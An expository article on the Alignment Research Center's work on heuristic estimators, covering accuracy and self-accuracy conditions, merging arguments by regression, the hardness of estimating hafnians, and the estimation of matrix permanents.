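In Kim and colleagues' definition, f gives each person x a score between 0 and 1, and y(x) is the correct label, 0 or 1. For every test c in a chosen class, the average of c(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) must be at most a small tolerance α. They note that if the class contained all possible tests, f would have to reproduce y exactly. Similarly, an estimator of mathematical expressions that was accurate for every predictor X would have to be exact, because taking X = Y − f(Y) makes the condition E_D[(Y − f(Y))²] = 0. It is therefore reasonable to require accuracy only for a limited set of predictors.

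### A worked example

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the definitions with expressions of the form Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where D draws c₁ and c₂ independently from the standard normal distribution. One example is 2 · 0.7 + 3 · (−5), which equals −13.6. Such expressions are trivial to compute, but they make the conditions easy to check.

The estimator f = 3c₂ ignores the first term, so its error is 2c₁. This error averages 0, so f is 1-accurate. The error times f is 6c₁c₂, which also averages 0, so f is self-accurate. The error times c₁ is 2c₁², which averages 2, so f is not c₁-accurate. The table shows the same checks and the mean squared error for some other estimators.

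| Estimator | 1-accurate | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | yes | 13 |
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + c₂ | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| 2c₁ + 1 | no | yes | no | 10 |
| c₁ + 1 | no | no | yes | 11 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

The estimator 2c₁ passes all three tests, but its mean squared error is more than twice that of 3c₂, which fails one. Accuracy only rules out errors that the chosen predictors could have corrected, and doesn't measure how close the estimates are to the truth.

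Accuracy is also not transitive. Let Y be a standard normal variable, and let f = Y + 1 and g = Y. Then f is g-accurate, because its error is always −1 and −1 · Y averages 0, and g is 1-accurate, because it has no error. But f is not 1-accurate, because it is always too high by 1. Showing that f is accurate with respect to a good estimator therefore does not show that f shares that estimator's good properties, so each predictor has to be checked separately.

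### Accuracy and squared error

Christiano and colleagues prove that f is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X to it cannot reduce its mean squared error. To see why, add cX to f, where c is a constant, and expand the square:

E_D[(Y − f − cX)²] = E_D[(Y − f)²] − 2c · E_D[(Y − f)X] + c² · E_D[X²].

If f is X-accurate, the middle term vanishes and the last term is never negative, so c = 0 is the best choice. If f is not X-accurate, the best choice is

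c = E_D[(Y − f)X] / E_D[X²],

which reduces the mean squared error by E_D[(Y − f)X]² / E_D[X²]. For f = 3c₂ and X = c₁, this gives c = 2 and a reduction of 4, which removes the error entirely. In the Alignment Research Center's phrase, an X-accurate estimator has "the right amount of X".

When X is f, adding cX multiplies f by 1 + c, so a self-accurate estimator is one that no rescaling can improve. The estimator 2c₁ + c₂ in the table is not self-accurate, and multiplying it by 1.4 reduces its mean squared error from 4 to 3.2. But the result, 2.8c₁ + 1.4c₂, is no longer c₁-accurate.

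Correcting for one predictor at a time can thus spoil the accuracy already achieved for another. This also happens to the forecaster who overreacted to the first digit, d, by estimating the sum at 2d + 81. The error times d averages −8.25, and d² averages 28.5, so the best correction using d alone is to subtract 0.29d. That lowers the average estimate from 90 to 88.7, so the estimator loses its 1-accuracy. Correcting for 1 and d together adds 4.5 − d and gives d + 85.5, which is accurate for both predictors.

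The joint correction works because the condition is linear in X. An estimator that is accurate for X₁, …, Xₘ is accurate for every weighted sum of them, so no weighted sum can improve it. If the estimator is a weighted sum of the predictors, it is the one with the smallest mean squared error, which is what least-squares regression calculates. The regression estimator is also self-accurate, because it is one of those weighted sums.

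Unlike in usual regression practice, there is no constant term unless 1 is one of the predictors, and the weights are the exact best weights for the whole of D rather than estimates from a sample. The regression estimator is the unique multiaccurate estimator only among weighted sums of the predictors. Adding anything uncorrelated with all the predictors preserves multiaccuracy, though it may break self-accuracy.

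### Arguments as programs

To apply these definitions to G, Christiano and colleagues replace f(Y) with G(Y | Π). But so far, each heuristic argument has been a computation about one expression, such as the proof that the sixth decimal of √101 is 5. That proof is irrelevant to a sum that begins with √5,003, and the average over D includes many such sums.

An argument therefore becomes a program that takes Y as its input. In the digit example, the program could read the first integer in the expression and calculate the sixth decimal digit of its square root. G runs the program on each Y it estimates. The earlier meaning remains as a special case, because a complete record of the program's run on one expression, including the program's code, is a computation about that expression.

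A set of arguments Π_X makes G X-accurate if

E_D[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0

for every Π that contains Π_X. As with respect for proofs, further arguments may change the estimate but cannot remove the guarantee. G is X-accurate if a short Π_X of this kind exists. "Short" means that the computations in Π_X take time at most polynomial in the time needed to compute X. Without the limit, Π_X could consist of a full calculation of Y, and every estimator that respects proofs would pass.

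The table puts the new properties beside the ones they replace. In each row, Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π.

| Judged by G itself | Judged by an average over D |
|---|---|
| Iterated estimation: G(G(Y ∣ Π) ∣ Π₁) = G(Y ∣ Π₁) | 1-accuracy: E_D[Y − G(Y ∣ Π)] = 0 |
| Error orthogonality: G((Y − G(Y ∣ Π)) · G(X ∣ Π₁) ∣ Π₂) = 0 | Self-accuracy: E_D[(Y − G(Y ∣ Π)) · G(Y ∣ Π₁)] = 0 |

For 1-accuracy, Π must also contain the arguments that make G 1-accurate. Self-accuracy has to hold for every Π and every subset Π₁. (The paper's own summary of the properties has the subset relation in self-accuracy the wrong way round, evidently a slip. Its formal definition agrees with the table.)

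Self-accuracy is narrower than error orthogonality in one respect, because it covers only G's estimates of Y from fewer arguments, whereas error orthogonality covers G's estimates of any other expression X. Multiaccuracy partly makes up for this by allowing other predictors.

Accuracy is also more demanding, because it depends on the true values. An estimator that returns 0 for every expression satisfies both properties in the left-hand column and is self-accurate, but it isn't X-accurate for any predictor X whose product with Y has a nonzero average. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center describes accuracy as a completeness condition. A multiaccurate G has to use the predictors in S.

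Multiaccuracy also requires G to combine arguments. Suppose one set of arguments makes G accurate for X₁ and another makes it accurate for X₂. Given both sets, G must be accurate for X₁ and X₂ at once, so it can't just follow one set and disregard the other.

### Merging by regression

Regression gives a recipe for such a merge. Let e₁, …, eₘ be the estimates G makes from each of the arguments π₁, …, πₘ alone. Christiano and colleagues consider an estimator that merges them as

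G(Y | Π) = β₁e₁ + … + βₘeₘ, with β = M⁺b.

Here b is the vector of averages bᵢ = E_D[Y · eᵢ], and M is the Gram matrix, with entries Mᵢⱼ = E_D[eᵢ · eⱼ]. M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M, which is defined even when M has no inverse, for example because two arguments yield the same estimate.

This merge is self-accurate. The weights β solve the equations Mβ = b, so for each j,

E_D[(Y − β₁e₁ − … − βₘeₘ) · eⱼ] = bⱼ − (Mβ)ⱼ = 0.

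The merged estimate is therefore accurate with respect to every eⱼ. An estimate made from a subset of the arguments is a weighted sum of some of the eⱼ, so the merged estimate is also accurate with respect to that estimate, as self-accuracy requires. If G can use many different arguments, self-accuracy makes it multiaccurate for an equally varied set of predictors.

The recipe must also hold for a single argument, where it reduces to e₁ = (b₁/M₁₁) · e₁. Unless e₁ is always 0, this requires b₁ = M₁₁, so each estimate must be self-accurate before any merging. Self-accuracy also means that bᵢ, the average of eᵢ · Y, equals the mean square of eᵢ, so we can find it without knowing Y. We then still need the average of eᵢ · eⱼ for each pair of different arguments.

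A small example shows why the merge needs them. Let Y = c₁ + c₂ + c₃, where the terms are independent standard normals, and let e₁ = c₁ + c₂ and e₂ = c₂ + c₃. Each estimate has a mean squared error of 1. Adding them counts c₂ twice and leaves the error at 1, while averaging them reduces it to 1/2. For the regression, the mean squares are 2 and the mean product is 1, so the weights satisfy 2β + β = 2. Each weight is therefore 2/3, which reduces the error to 1/3.

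When two self-accurate estimates have the same mean square v and their product averages r, the regression gives each of them the weight v/(v + r). If r is 0, the estimates account for separate parts of Y and the merge adds them. If r equals v, they are the same estimate and the merge returns it unchanged. The values of e₁ and e₂ on a single expression aren't enough for G to distinguish these cases, because v and r are averages over all of D.

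### Sampling the averages

Christiano and colleagues show that finding r by sampling can fail badly. This method draws many expressions from D, multiplies the two estimates for each, and averages the results. Suppose e₁ and e₂ are the same product of n independent standard normal numbers. Then e₁e₂ is the product of the n squares. Each square averages 1, so r = 1. The fourth power of each number averages 3, so the variance of e₁e₂ is 3ⁿ − 1.

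For n = 20, the variance is about 3.5 billion, so it takes about 3.5 billion samples to bring the typical error of the average down to 1. An error of 1 is still too large to distinguish r = 1 from r = 0, or counting the estimate once from counting it twice. A few enormous values account for most of the average, while a typical product of twenty squares is around 10⁻¹¹, so r will almost always appear to be 0 in a sample of ordinary size.

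Sampling is unnecessary here because the two products are visibly identical. When the overlap is less obvious, computing r exactly can be #P-hard even if both estimates are easy to compute.

Fairness researchers do not face this problem. Kim and colleagues start with an existing predictor and a fairly small set of labeled examples. A simple learning algorithm searches for a function that correlates with the predictor's current errors, and their method adjusts the predictions accordingly, repeating until the correlations fall below the tolerance. These functions and the errors all lie between −1 and 1, so no rare value can dominate an average. The researchers also have the correct label for each example, whereas heuristic estimators are usually needed for expressions whose values nobody can compute.

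### Which distribution?

Christiano and colleagues consider the choice of D perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy, because it seems arbitrary. An expression does not come with a distribution, and different distributions can require different estimates.

The sum of twenty digits shows how large the difference can be. If D draws the twenty integers independently, the accurate estimate rises from 90 to 90.5 once the first digit is known to be 5. But the integers 101 to 120 are consecutive, so the original sum also belongs to the family in which D draws a random starting point up to 10¹⁸ and takes the next nineteen integers along with it. The square roots of twenty consecutive integers of that size usually lie within about a hundred-millionth of one another, so their sixth decimals are almost always the same. Under this D, learning that the first digit is 5 raises the accurate estimate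 from 90 to about 100.

Since 101 is small, we could restrict D to small numbers, but there is no natural place to stop narrowing it. A wide D allows estimates that ignore relevant features of the expression. But if D contains only the expression in question, 1-accuracy requires f(Y) = Y, so the estimator has to return exactly 78. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they choose which group of people to compare a patient with, and call it the reference class problem.

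Kim and colleagues have a better reason to choose a particular D. Their predictor will score real people, so they want D to reflect the population. But they suggest that D could instead be aspirational and give more weight to groups that have suffered discrimination.

D plays the role for mathematical expressions that a prior plays for a Bayesian reasoner, and someone has to choose it. Christiano and colleagues accept that a background distribution may be useful as a crutch, but they want an account that needs none. They also had trouble making accurate merges efficient and keeping them from going negative where they should not. For these reasons, they rejected accuracy as a substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality.

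The objection is weaker when the problem itself specifies how the expressions arise. For example, after ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set out a more concrete goal for the research, ARC launched a contest to improve its estimation algorithms for random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks with randomly drawn weights. The contest problem includes the rule for drawing the weights, so the choice of D needs no separate justification.

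## Estimating products of normal variables: when accuracy is too costly

Even if everyone agrees on the distribution D, an accurate estimator may take too long to compute. Christiano and colleagues show how this can happen when estimating the average product of several normal variables. We can work out the smallest cases of this problem by hand.

They chose this problem because it is one of the simplest estimation problems whose exact answer is infeasible to compute, and because it contains the main difficulty in estimating the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which combines its inputs through addition and multiplication gates. Linearity of expectation handles the addition gates, but there is no similar rule for multiplication.

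### A sum over pairings

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be possibly correlated normal random variables with mean 0, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, with entries Σᵢⱼ = Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ). The task is to find the mean of the product Z₁Z₂⋯Zₙ from Σ.

Isserlis' theorem, from 1918, gives the exact answer. We list every way of dividing the variables into pairs, multiply the covariances of the pairs in each pairing, and add up the results. If n is odd there are no pairings, and the average is 0. For four variables there are three:

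E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

We call the three terms p, q and r. As a check, if all four variables are the same standard normal variable, then every covariance is 1 and the sum is 3, which is the average fourth power of that variable.

The theorem is related to the additive default for the presumption of independence, which sets unknown joint cumulants to 0. For jointly normal variables, every joint cumulant of three or more variables is 0, so the default is exact and the means and covariances determine the expected product.

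Mathematicians call this sum the hafnian of Σ. It has one term for each way of pairing the variables, so there are 15 terms for six variables, 654,729,075 for twenty, and about 3 × 10²³ for forty.

A better method than adding up all the terms is unlikely to be efficient, because computing the hafnian is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists. The hardness result follows from a theorem Valiant proved in 1979 about the permanent, a special case of the hafnian.

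Measuring accuracy also requires a distribution over problems, D. Christiano and colleagues draw each covariance independently from the standard normal distribution. The variances on the diagonal of Σ don't affect the answer, because no variable pairs with itself, so they can be large enough to make Σ a valid covariance matrix.

For a fixed Σ, the variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are random, and Isserlis' theorem averages over them. Σ is also random, drawn from D. From here on, Y is the hafnian, which is one number for each Σ, and all averages are over D.

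### Partial sums

The heuristic arguments in this problem are partial sums, which add up the terms for only some of the pairings. With four variables, p + q is a partial sum that leaves out r.

Each partial sum is 1-accurate and self-accurate on its own. Each of p, q and r is a product of two independent numbers that average 0, so p, q, r and Y all average 0. The product of any two of the terms also averages 0, because they use different covariances. For example, the error of p + q is r, and r(p + q) averages 0.

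With six or more variables, two different pairings can share pairs. For example, one pairing might join 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, while another joins 1 with 2, 3 with 5 and 4 with 6. The product of their terms is Σ₁₂² · Σ₃₄ · Σ₅₆ · Σ₃₅ · Σ₄₆. This product still averages 0, because Σ₃₄ appears only once and is independent of the rest. Two different pairings always differ in at least one pair, so the same reasoning works for any n.

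Each term has a mean square of 1, so the mean squared error of a partial sum equals the number of pairings it leaves out.

Now suppose one argument gives X₁ = p + q and another gives X₂ = q + r. Each has a mean squared error of 1. They have only q in common, just as c₁ + c₂ and c₂ + c₃ had only c₂ in common in the earlier regression example, so the weights are again 2/3 each. The merged estimate is

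f = ⅔X₁ + ⅔X₂ = ⅔p + 4⁄3 q + ⅔r.

The error of f is (p − q + r)/3, which has a mean square of 1/3. Multiplying the error by X₁ or X₂ gives an average of (1 − 1)/3 = 0, so f is accurate for both.

For example, if p = 1, q = 0.5 and r = 0.5, then Y = 2. The separate estimates are 1.5 and 1, and the merged one is about 1.67.

We could do better by subtracting q by hand, since X₁ + X₂ − q is exactly Y. But no weighted sum of X₁ and X₂ can remove the extra q without also reducing p or r. In a large problem, the overlap may be a sum of exponentially many terms, and there may be no quick way to compute it.

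### Pairing structures

Partial sums are useful only if we can compute them, and this is sometimes possible even when they contain an enormous number of terms. Christiano and colleagues describe such sums with pairing structures, which they build from three rules:

- A single pair of variables {i, j} is a structure that contains one pairing.
- If two structures cover the same variables and have no pairing in common, their union is a structure that contains all the pairings of both.
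- If two structures cover separate sets of variables, their product is a structure that contains every pairing formed by joining a pairing from one to a pairing from the other.

The same rules give a way to compute the partial sum. It is Σᵢⱼ for a single pair, the sum of the two parts' partial sums for a union, and the product of the two parts' partial sums for a product. This takes time proportional to the size of the structure, which is the number of single pairs, unions and products used to build it. The two parts of a union can't have any pairings in common, because the sum would then count some terms twice.

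For example, divide forty variables into ten groups of four and allow only pairings within the groups. Each group has three pairings, so the structure contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. Its partial sum is the product of ten factors, the first of which is

Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

The structure has size 119, and computing the sum takes 39 multiplications and 20 additions.

These 59,049 pairings are still a negligible share of the 3 × 10²³, so the estimate is hardly better than always answering 0. We therefore learn little from the problem about how good an estimate could be. It does test whether an estimator can combine arguments correctly, which is as simple as possible for D because any two different terms are uncorrelated.

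### Counting the shared pairings

Let T and U be two pairing structures on the same variables, and let X_T and X_U be their partial sums. To merge them by regression, we need the average of X_T · X_U. When we multiply out the two sums, each product of two different terms averages 0, and each term that appears in both sums contributes the average of its square, which is 1. The average of X_T · X_U is therefore the number of pairings that T and U share.

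Christiano and colleagues prove that computing this number is #P-hard. Their proof turns any formula made of three-variable clauses, like the ones in Neyman's examples, into two pairing structures that share exactly as many pairings as the formula has solutions. An efficient method for counting shared pairings could therefore be used to count solutions efficiently.

Suppose the formula has m logical variables and k clauses of three places each, for 3k places in all. The proof assigns four normal variables to each place, two on the left and two on the right, and uses two of the ways to pair them. The straight pairing, which represents "false", joins top left to top right and bottom left to bottom right. The crossed pairing, which represents "true", joins top left to bottom right and bottom left to top right.

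T ensures that each logical variable has the same value everywhere. It is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor is the union of two options, one with straight pairings at every occurrence of the variable and one with crossed pairings at every occurrence. T therefore has 2ᵐ pairings, one for each truth assignment.

U ensures that every clause is true. For each clause, it contains the union of the seven combinations of values, out of eight, that make the clause true. U is the product over all the clauses, so it has 7ᵏ pairings, many of which give the same logical variable different values in different clauses.

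A pairing in both structures gives each variable a single value and makes every clause true, so it corresponds to a solution, and every solution gives such a pairing. Both structures are small because T lists each place twice and U lists it seven times.

The formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄) gives 24 normal variables. T has 2⁴ = 16 pairings and U has 7² = 49. T and U share 12 pairings because 12 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula.

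Finding the regression weights is just as hard as counting the shared pairings. If T has a pairings, U has b, and they share c, the weights are

- b(a − c) / (ab − c²) for X_T
- a(b − c) / (ab − c²) for X_U

We can find a and b quickly by adding the counts at each union and multiplying them at each product, so only c is difficult to compute. Given the weights β_T and β_U, we could also find c, because c = a(1 − β_T)/β_U. (If β_U is 0, then T contains all of U and c = b.) In the example, β_T = 0.30625 and β_U = 0.925, so c = 16 × 0.69375/0.925 = 12.

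Even finding out whether T and U share any pairings is hard, because the answer would tell us whether the formula has a solution. If they share none, the right merge is to add the two partial sums. So in some cases we can compute both estimates quickly but can't efficiently tell whether adding them would count any pairing twice.

The theorem is about the worst case. The proof constructs T and U to encode a difficult formula, while the arguments people supply in practice might overlap in ways that are easy to count. But an estimator with guaranteed accuracy has to handle every pair of structures, including the proof's T and U.

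### Merges that aren't weighted sums

If #P-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, the theorem rules out an efficient exact merge by regression. Regression gives the only accurate merge that is a weighted sum of X_T and X_U. An estimator could combine X_T and X_U in another way, or use Σ directly.

The most natural alternative is to add every term that appears in T or U, counting shared terms once. In the small example, this gives p + q + r. This sum is accurate for both partial sums and for itself, because the terms it leaves out are uncorrelated with the terms it includes.

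The same theorem rules this out. If a program could compute this sum efficiently for every Σ, we could run it with all the covariances between different variables set to 1. Every term would then be 1, so the program would return a + b − c, the number of pairings in the combined set, and we could solve for c.

If we give up self-accuracy, we can use an estimate that takes less computation. In the small example, the estimate 2p + 2r has the error −p + q − r, which is uncorrelated with both p + q and q + r, so the estimate is accurate for X₁ and X₂. But its mean squared error is 3, which is no better than always answering 0.

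The same trick works whenever we can find one pairing that is in T but not U and another that is in U but not T. We multiply the first pairing's term by a and the second's by b, and add the results. If T and U have billions of pairings, this estimate is the sum of just two terms, each multiplied by billions, so it is useless even though it passes both accuracy tests.

Self-accuracy excludes such estimates, and Christiano and colleagues include it in both of the conjectures they make:

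- No polynomial-time algorithm can take any two pairing structures T and U and produce an efficiently computable estimator that is accurate for 1, X_T, X_U and itself (Conjecture 4.10).
- No polynomial-time heuristic estimator is self-accurate and also accurate for the partial sums of all pairing structures, for every n (Conjecture 4.11).

The second conjecture is somewhat stronger because the argument for T could contain advice on how to merge X_T with other partial sums, such as the number of pairings that T shares with them. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the estimator would seem to need advice about every pair of structures. The number of possible partners for T grows exponentially with their size, and an argument has to be short.

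They do not prove either conjecture. If P equalled PP, an efficient algorithm could count the shared pairings exactly, and regression would then give an efficient, accurate merge. An unconditional proof of either conjecture would therefore also show that P and PP are different, which nobody has done. A more realistic goal would be to prove the conjectures assuming that P and PP are different, as Neyman did for his theorem about estimates between 0 and 1.

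### Accuracy within a tolerance

Exact accuracy may be too much to ask, so Christiano and colleagues also define an approximate version. An estimator f is (ε, X)-accurate if

(E_D[(Y − f) · X])² ≤ ε² · E_D[X²] · E_D[f²].

In other words, if we correct f by adding the best multiple of X, the mean square of the correction must be at most ε² times the mean square of f. If ε is 0.05, for example, the typical size of the correction is at most 5 per cent of that of f.

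The table applies the definition to five estimators for four variables.

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Smallest ε for X₁ and X₂ | Smallest ε for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½X₁ + ½X₂ | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| ⅔X₁ + ⅔X₂ | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7X₁ + 0.7X₂ | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| X₁ + X₂ | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 2p + 2r | 3.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Weights of 0.7 are close enough to 2/3 to pass with ε = 0.05, so the algorithm doesn't need to know the overlap exactly.

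The tolerance depends on the size of f, so an estimator could pass the test for X by being large. The estimator 100 · Σ₁₂ is unrelated to Y, X₁ or X₂, yet it is (0.02, X₁)-accurate because its mean square of 10,000 makes the tolerance so large. However, it is accurate with respect to itself only if ε is at least 1. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues also require approximate self-accuracy.

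They considered defining the tolerance differently, by requiring the average of f · X to be within a factor of 1 ± ε of the average of Y · X. But if X is uncorrelated with Y, this would force f to be exactly uncorrelated with X too.

### Sampling pairings

Sampling expressions from D is a poor way to find an overlap, but in this problem we can sample pairings instead. We draw pairings at random from U and check whether each one is also in T. Each check gives a yes or no, so there are no extreme values. The fraction of draws in T estimates c/b, and we know b, so multiplying by b gives an estimate of c.

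Both steps are easy with pairing structures. To draw from a product, we draw from each part and join the results. To draw from a union, we choose one of the two parts with probability proportional to its number of pairings and draw from that part. To check whether a pairing is in a union, we check whether it is in either part. To check whether it is in a product, we first check that no pair straddles the two sets of variables, then split the pairing between the sets and check each piece.

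Christiano and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for merging m partial sums:

1. Count the pairings in each structure and put the structures in order of size.
2. For every two structures, draw a pairing from the smaller one and check whether it is in the larger one.
3. Use the results so far to estimate the correlation between every two partial sums. For T and U, the correlation is c/√(ab).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough samples, according to a rule that depends on the estimated correlations.
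5. Calculate the regression weights from the estimated correlations and return the weighted sum.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting estimator is approximately accurate, with tolerance ε, for 1, for all m partial sums and for itself (Theorem 4.15). The probability is over the algorithm's random draws, since an unlucky sample can produce bad weights. The expected number of rounds is at most of order

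m²(m² + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²σ⁴),

where σ is the smallest singular value of the table of correlations. Roughly speaking, σ measures how close the partial sums come to being redundant. If we rescale them all to have a mean square of 1 and combine them with weights whose squares add up to 1, σ is the smallest mean square that the combination can have. For two partial sums with a correlation of ρ ≥ 0, it is 1 − ρ.

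The factor 1/σ⁴ comes from regression. To find the weights, the algorithm inverts the table of correlations, which can magnify errors in the table by a factor of about 1/σ². Those errors must therefore be smaller than about εσ²/m. Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing them by a factor of 1/σ² takes 1/σ⁴ times as many samples.

Even easy cases can require a lot of sampling. If X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 1/2, then σ = 1/2, and with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the stopping rule in the proof requires about 41 million rounds. With σ = 0.05, it would require ten thousand times as many.

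### Nearly redundant partial sums

The running time is polynomial in 1/σ, but σ can be exponentially small. Suppose T and U each have N pairings and share all but one. Their correlation is (N − 1)/N, so σ = 1/N. If N is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, then 1/σ⁴ is about 10³⁸. Also, σ isn't known in advance and is hard to approximate.

With only two partial sums, we can easily avoid this by ignoring one of them. Suppose T has at least as many pairings as U, and we use X_T alone as the estimate. This estimate is exactly self-accurate. Its error times X_U averages b − c, and the smallest ε that works for X_U is (b − c)/√(ab), which is never more than 1 − ρ = σ. So if σ is below the tolerance, we can discard X_U, and if it isn't, the sampling algorithm finishes in a reasonable time.

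This shortcut does not obviously extend to many partial sums. Even if the sums all differ clearly from one another, some weighted combination of them may nearly cancel. The regression weights can then be exponentially large in m, and the estimate is a small difference between huge terms.

Christiano and colleagues considered ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights. They believe it would give an estimator that is approximately accurate for every partial sum, using a number of samples that doesn't depend on σ. But they do not expect the estimator to be self-accurate in general.

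An exact regression merge is self-accurate. If the merge is only approximately accurate, the error still correlates slightly with each partial sum, and the weights multiply these correlations. For example, let f = 1,000X₁ − 999X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are partial sums rescaled to have a mean square of 1. If the error times X₁ averages 0.01 and the error times X₂ averages −0.01, then the error times f averages 10 + 9.99 = 19.99.

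Ridge regression leaves this kind of correlation. If λ is the penalty strength and βᵢ is the weight on the i-th rescaled partial sum, the average product of the error and that partial sum is λβᵢ. The average product of the error and f is therefore λ times the sum of the squared weights. A smaller λ reduces each correlation but also allows larger weights, so it's unclear whether any choice of λ would make both kinds of error small enough.

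The Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper says that the researchers do not know how to merge these estimates, even approximately, but are not confident that it is impossible. The paper says that any such algorithm would probably not be simple.

G would also need to merge estimates that are already merges. Unions only work for structures with no pairing in common, so they can't represent ⅔X₁ + ⅔X₂, in which q has a different weight from p and r. Christiano and colleagues propose a more general kind of structure that gives each pairing a weight. The merge would then be the weighted sum of two structures that best approximates the sum over all pairings, instead of their union. They leave open whether an algorithm could approximately merge arguments of this kind.

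As of October 2026, nobody appears to have settled either conjecture or found an approximate merge whose running time doesn't depend on σ. Recent work on random hafnians concerns other questions. For example, *Shifted Anticoncentration for Real Gram Hafnians and Symmetric Gaussian Hafnians* (2026) studies anticoncentration, the tendency of a random quantity not to cluster closely around any one value. ARC has moved on to related problems in which there are no supplied arguments to merge. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several in which the products themselves are random.

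## Estimating permanents: accuracy against non-negativity

Merging partial sums of a hafnian was hard because there was no quick way to calculate the weights. Christiano and colleagues also use regression to merge three estimates of a matrix's permanent, where the weights are easy to calculate. The merged estimate has a short formula and passes every accuracy test, but for some matrices it is negative when the permanent cannot be.

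The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of n! products, one for each way of picking an entry from every row so that no two share a column. Each product multiplies the picked entries together. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. If no entry is negative, no product is negative, so the permanent of a non-negative matrix is at least 0. An estimator that respects proofs has to be able to use this proof.

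The determinant adds up the same products but gives half of them a minus sign. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, while computing the permanent is #P-hard even if every entry is 0 or 1. *Optimizing and benchmarking the computation of the permanent of general matrices* (2025) presents software that picks the fastest of three exact methods for a given matrix, but none of them runs in polynomial time.

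### Three estimates

The permanent is n! times the average product when a random permutation decides which column each row uses. The columns chosen for different rows are not independent, because a permutation never uses a column twice. If we presume that they are independent, the average of the product becomes the product of the averages, and each factor is the mean of one row. This gives the row-sum estimate,

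E_row = n! × (r₁/n) × … × (rₙ/n),

where r₁, …, rₙ are the row sums.

We can also view the permutation as assigning a row to each column. Presuming that these assignments are independent gives the column-sum estimate, E_col, which has the same formula with the column sums c₁, …, cₙ in place of the row sums.

The matrix-sum estimate uses two random permutations, one for the rows and one for the columns. If we presume that all 2n choices are independent, each factor is the mean of the whole matrix, so

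E_ms = n! × (T/n²)ⁿ,

where T is the sum of all the entries.

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), E_row is 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5, E_col is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and E_ms is 2 × 2.5² = 12.5. The row-sum estimate includes products of two entries from the same column, the column-sum estimate includes products of two entries from the same row, and the matrix-sum estimate includes both, as well as squares of single entries.

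### What each estimate gets right

Let D draw every entry independently from the standard normal distribution. E_row is then the best guess for someone who knows which numbers are in each row but not their order. All orders are equally likely under D, and E_row is the average permanent over all of them. In the example, the permanent is 10 with the second row as it is and 11 with its entries swapped, and the average is 10.5. (Swapping the first row instead gives 11 as well, and swapping both gives 10 again.)

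If we group together all matrices that have the same numbers in each row, in any order, the error of E_row averages 0 within each group. It still does if we multiply it by a predictor that depends only on the contents of the rows, because such a predictor is constant within the group. The constant 1, E_row and E_ms are predictors of this kind, so E_row is accurate for all three. It isn't accurate for E_col, which depends on how the rows line up. For n = 3, the product of E_row's error and E_col averages 28/27. By the same reasoning, E_col is accurate for 1, itself and E_ms, but not for E_row.

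E_ms does worse. If n is even, it is never negative, so its average is too high, since the permanent averages 0 under D. If n is odd it is 1-accurate, but it is not self-accurate because it is usually too large. It includes terms such as A₁₁³, which have no counterpart in the permanent and can be very large for normal entries. The best rescaling multiplies it by

b = n!/(2n − 1)!!,

where (2n − 1)!! is the product of the odd numbers from 1 to 2n − 1. This is 2/5 for n = 3 and about 1/100 for n = 9. From here on, n is odd and at least 3.

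### The regression merge

The regression needs the average products of the estimates with one another and with the permanent. Let ρ = n!/nⁿ, which is 2/9 for n = 3. If we divide all the averages by n!, which is the mean square of the permanent, they are:

- ρ for E_row times itself or times the permanent, and the same for E_col
- ρ² for E_row times E_col
- ρ² for E_ms times E_row, E_col or the permanent
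- ρ²/b for E_ms times itself

The second of these shows that E_row and E_col have a correlation of only ρ. Each is ρ times a sum of nⁿ products, with one entry from each row for E_row and one from each column for E_col. The two sums share only the n! products that belong to the permanent. Different products are uncorrelated under D, so only the shared ones contribute to the correlation.

By symmetry, E_row and E_col get the same weight β, and E_ms gets a weight γ. The merge is accurate for E_row and for E_ms if

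β(1 + ρ) + γρ = 1 and 2β + γ/b = 1.

Solving these equations gives the merge

[(1 − ρb)(E_row + E_col) − (1 − ρ) · b · E_ms] / (1 + ρ − 2ρb).

For n = 3, this is (41 · E_row + 41 · E_col − 14 · E_ms)/47, with weights of about 0.87, 0.87 and −0.30. It needs no constant term, because the permanent and all three estimates average 0.

The weight on E_ms is negative because E_row and E_col each already contain the right amount of E_ms. Any merge that gives them a combined weight above 1 therefore contains too much and has to subtract some. This correction improves accuracy only slightly. For n = 3, the best merge of E_row and E_col alone explains 36.4 per cent of the variance in the permanent, and adding E_ms raises this to 37.3 per cent.

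### Where the merge fails

The table shows the regression merge for four non-negative 3 × 3 matrices. E_row and E_col are equal in every case.

| Matrix | Permanent | E_row and E_col | E_ms | Regression merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 and eight 0s | 0 | 0 | 0.0082 | −0.0025 |
| One 1 and eight 0.01s | 0.000204 | 0.000204 | 0.0104 | −0.0027 |
| A 2 × 2 block of 1s, the rest 0s | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.16 |
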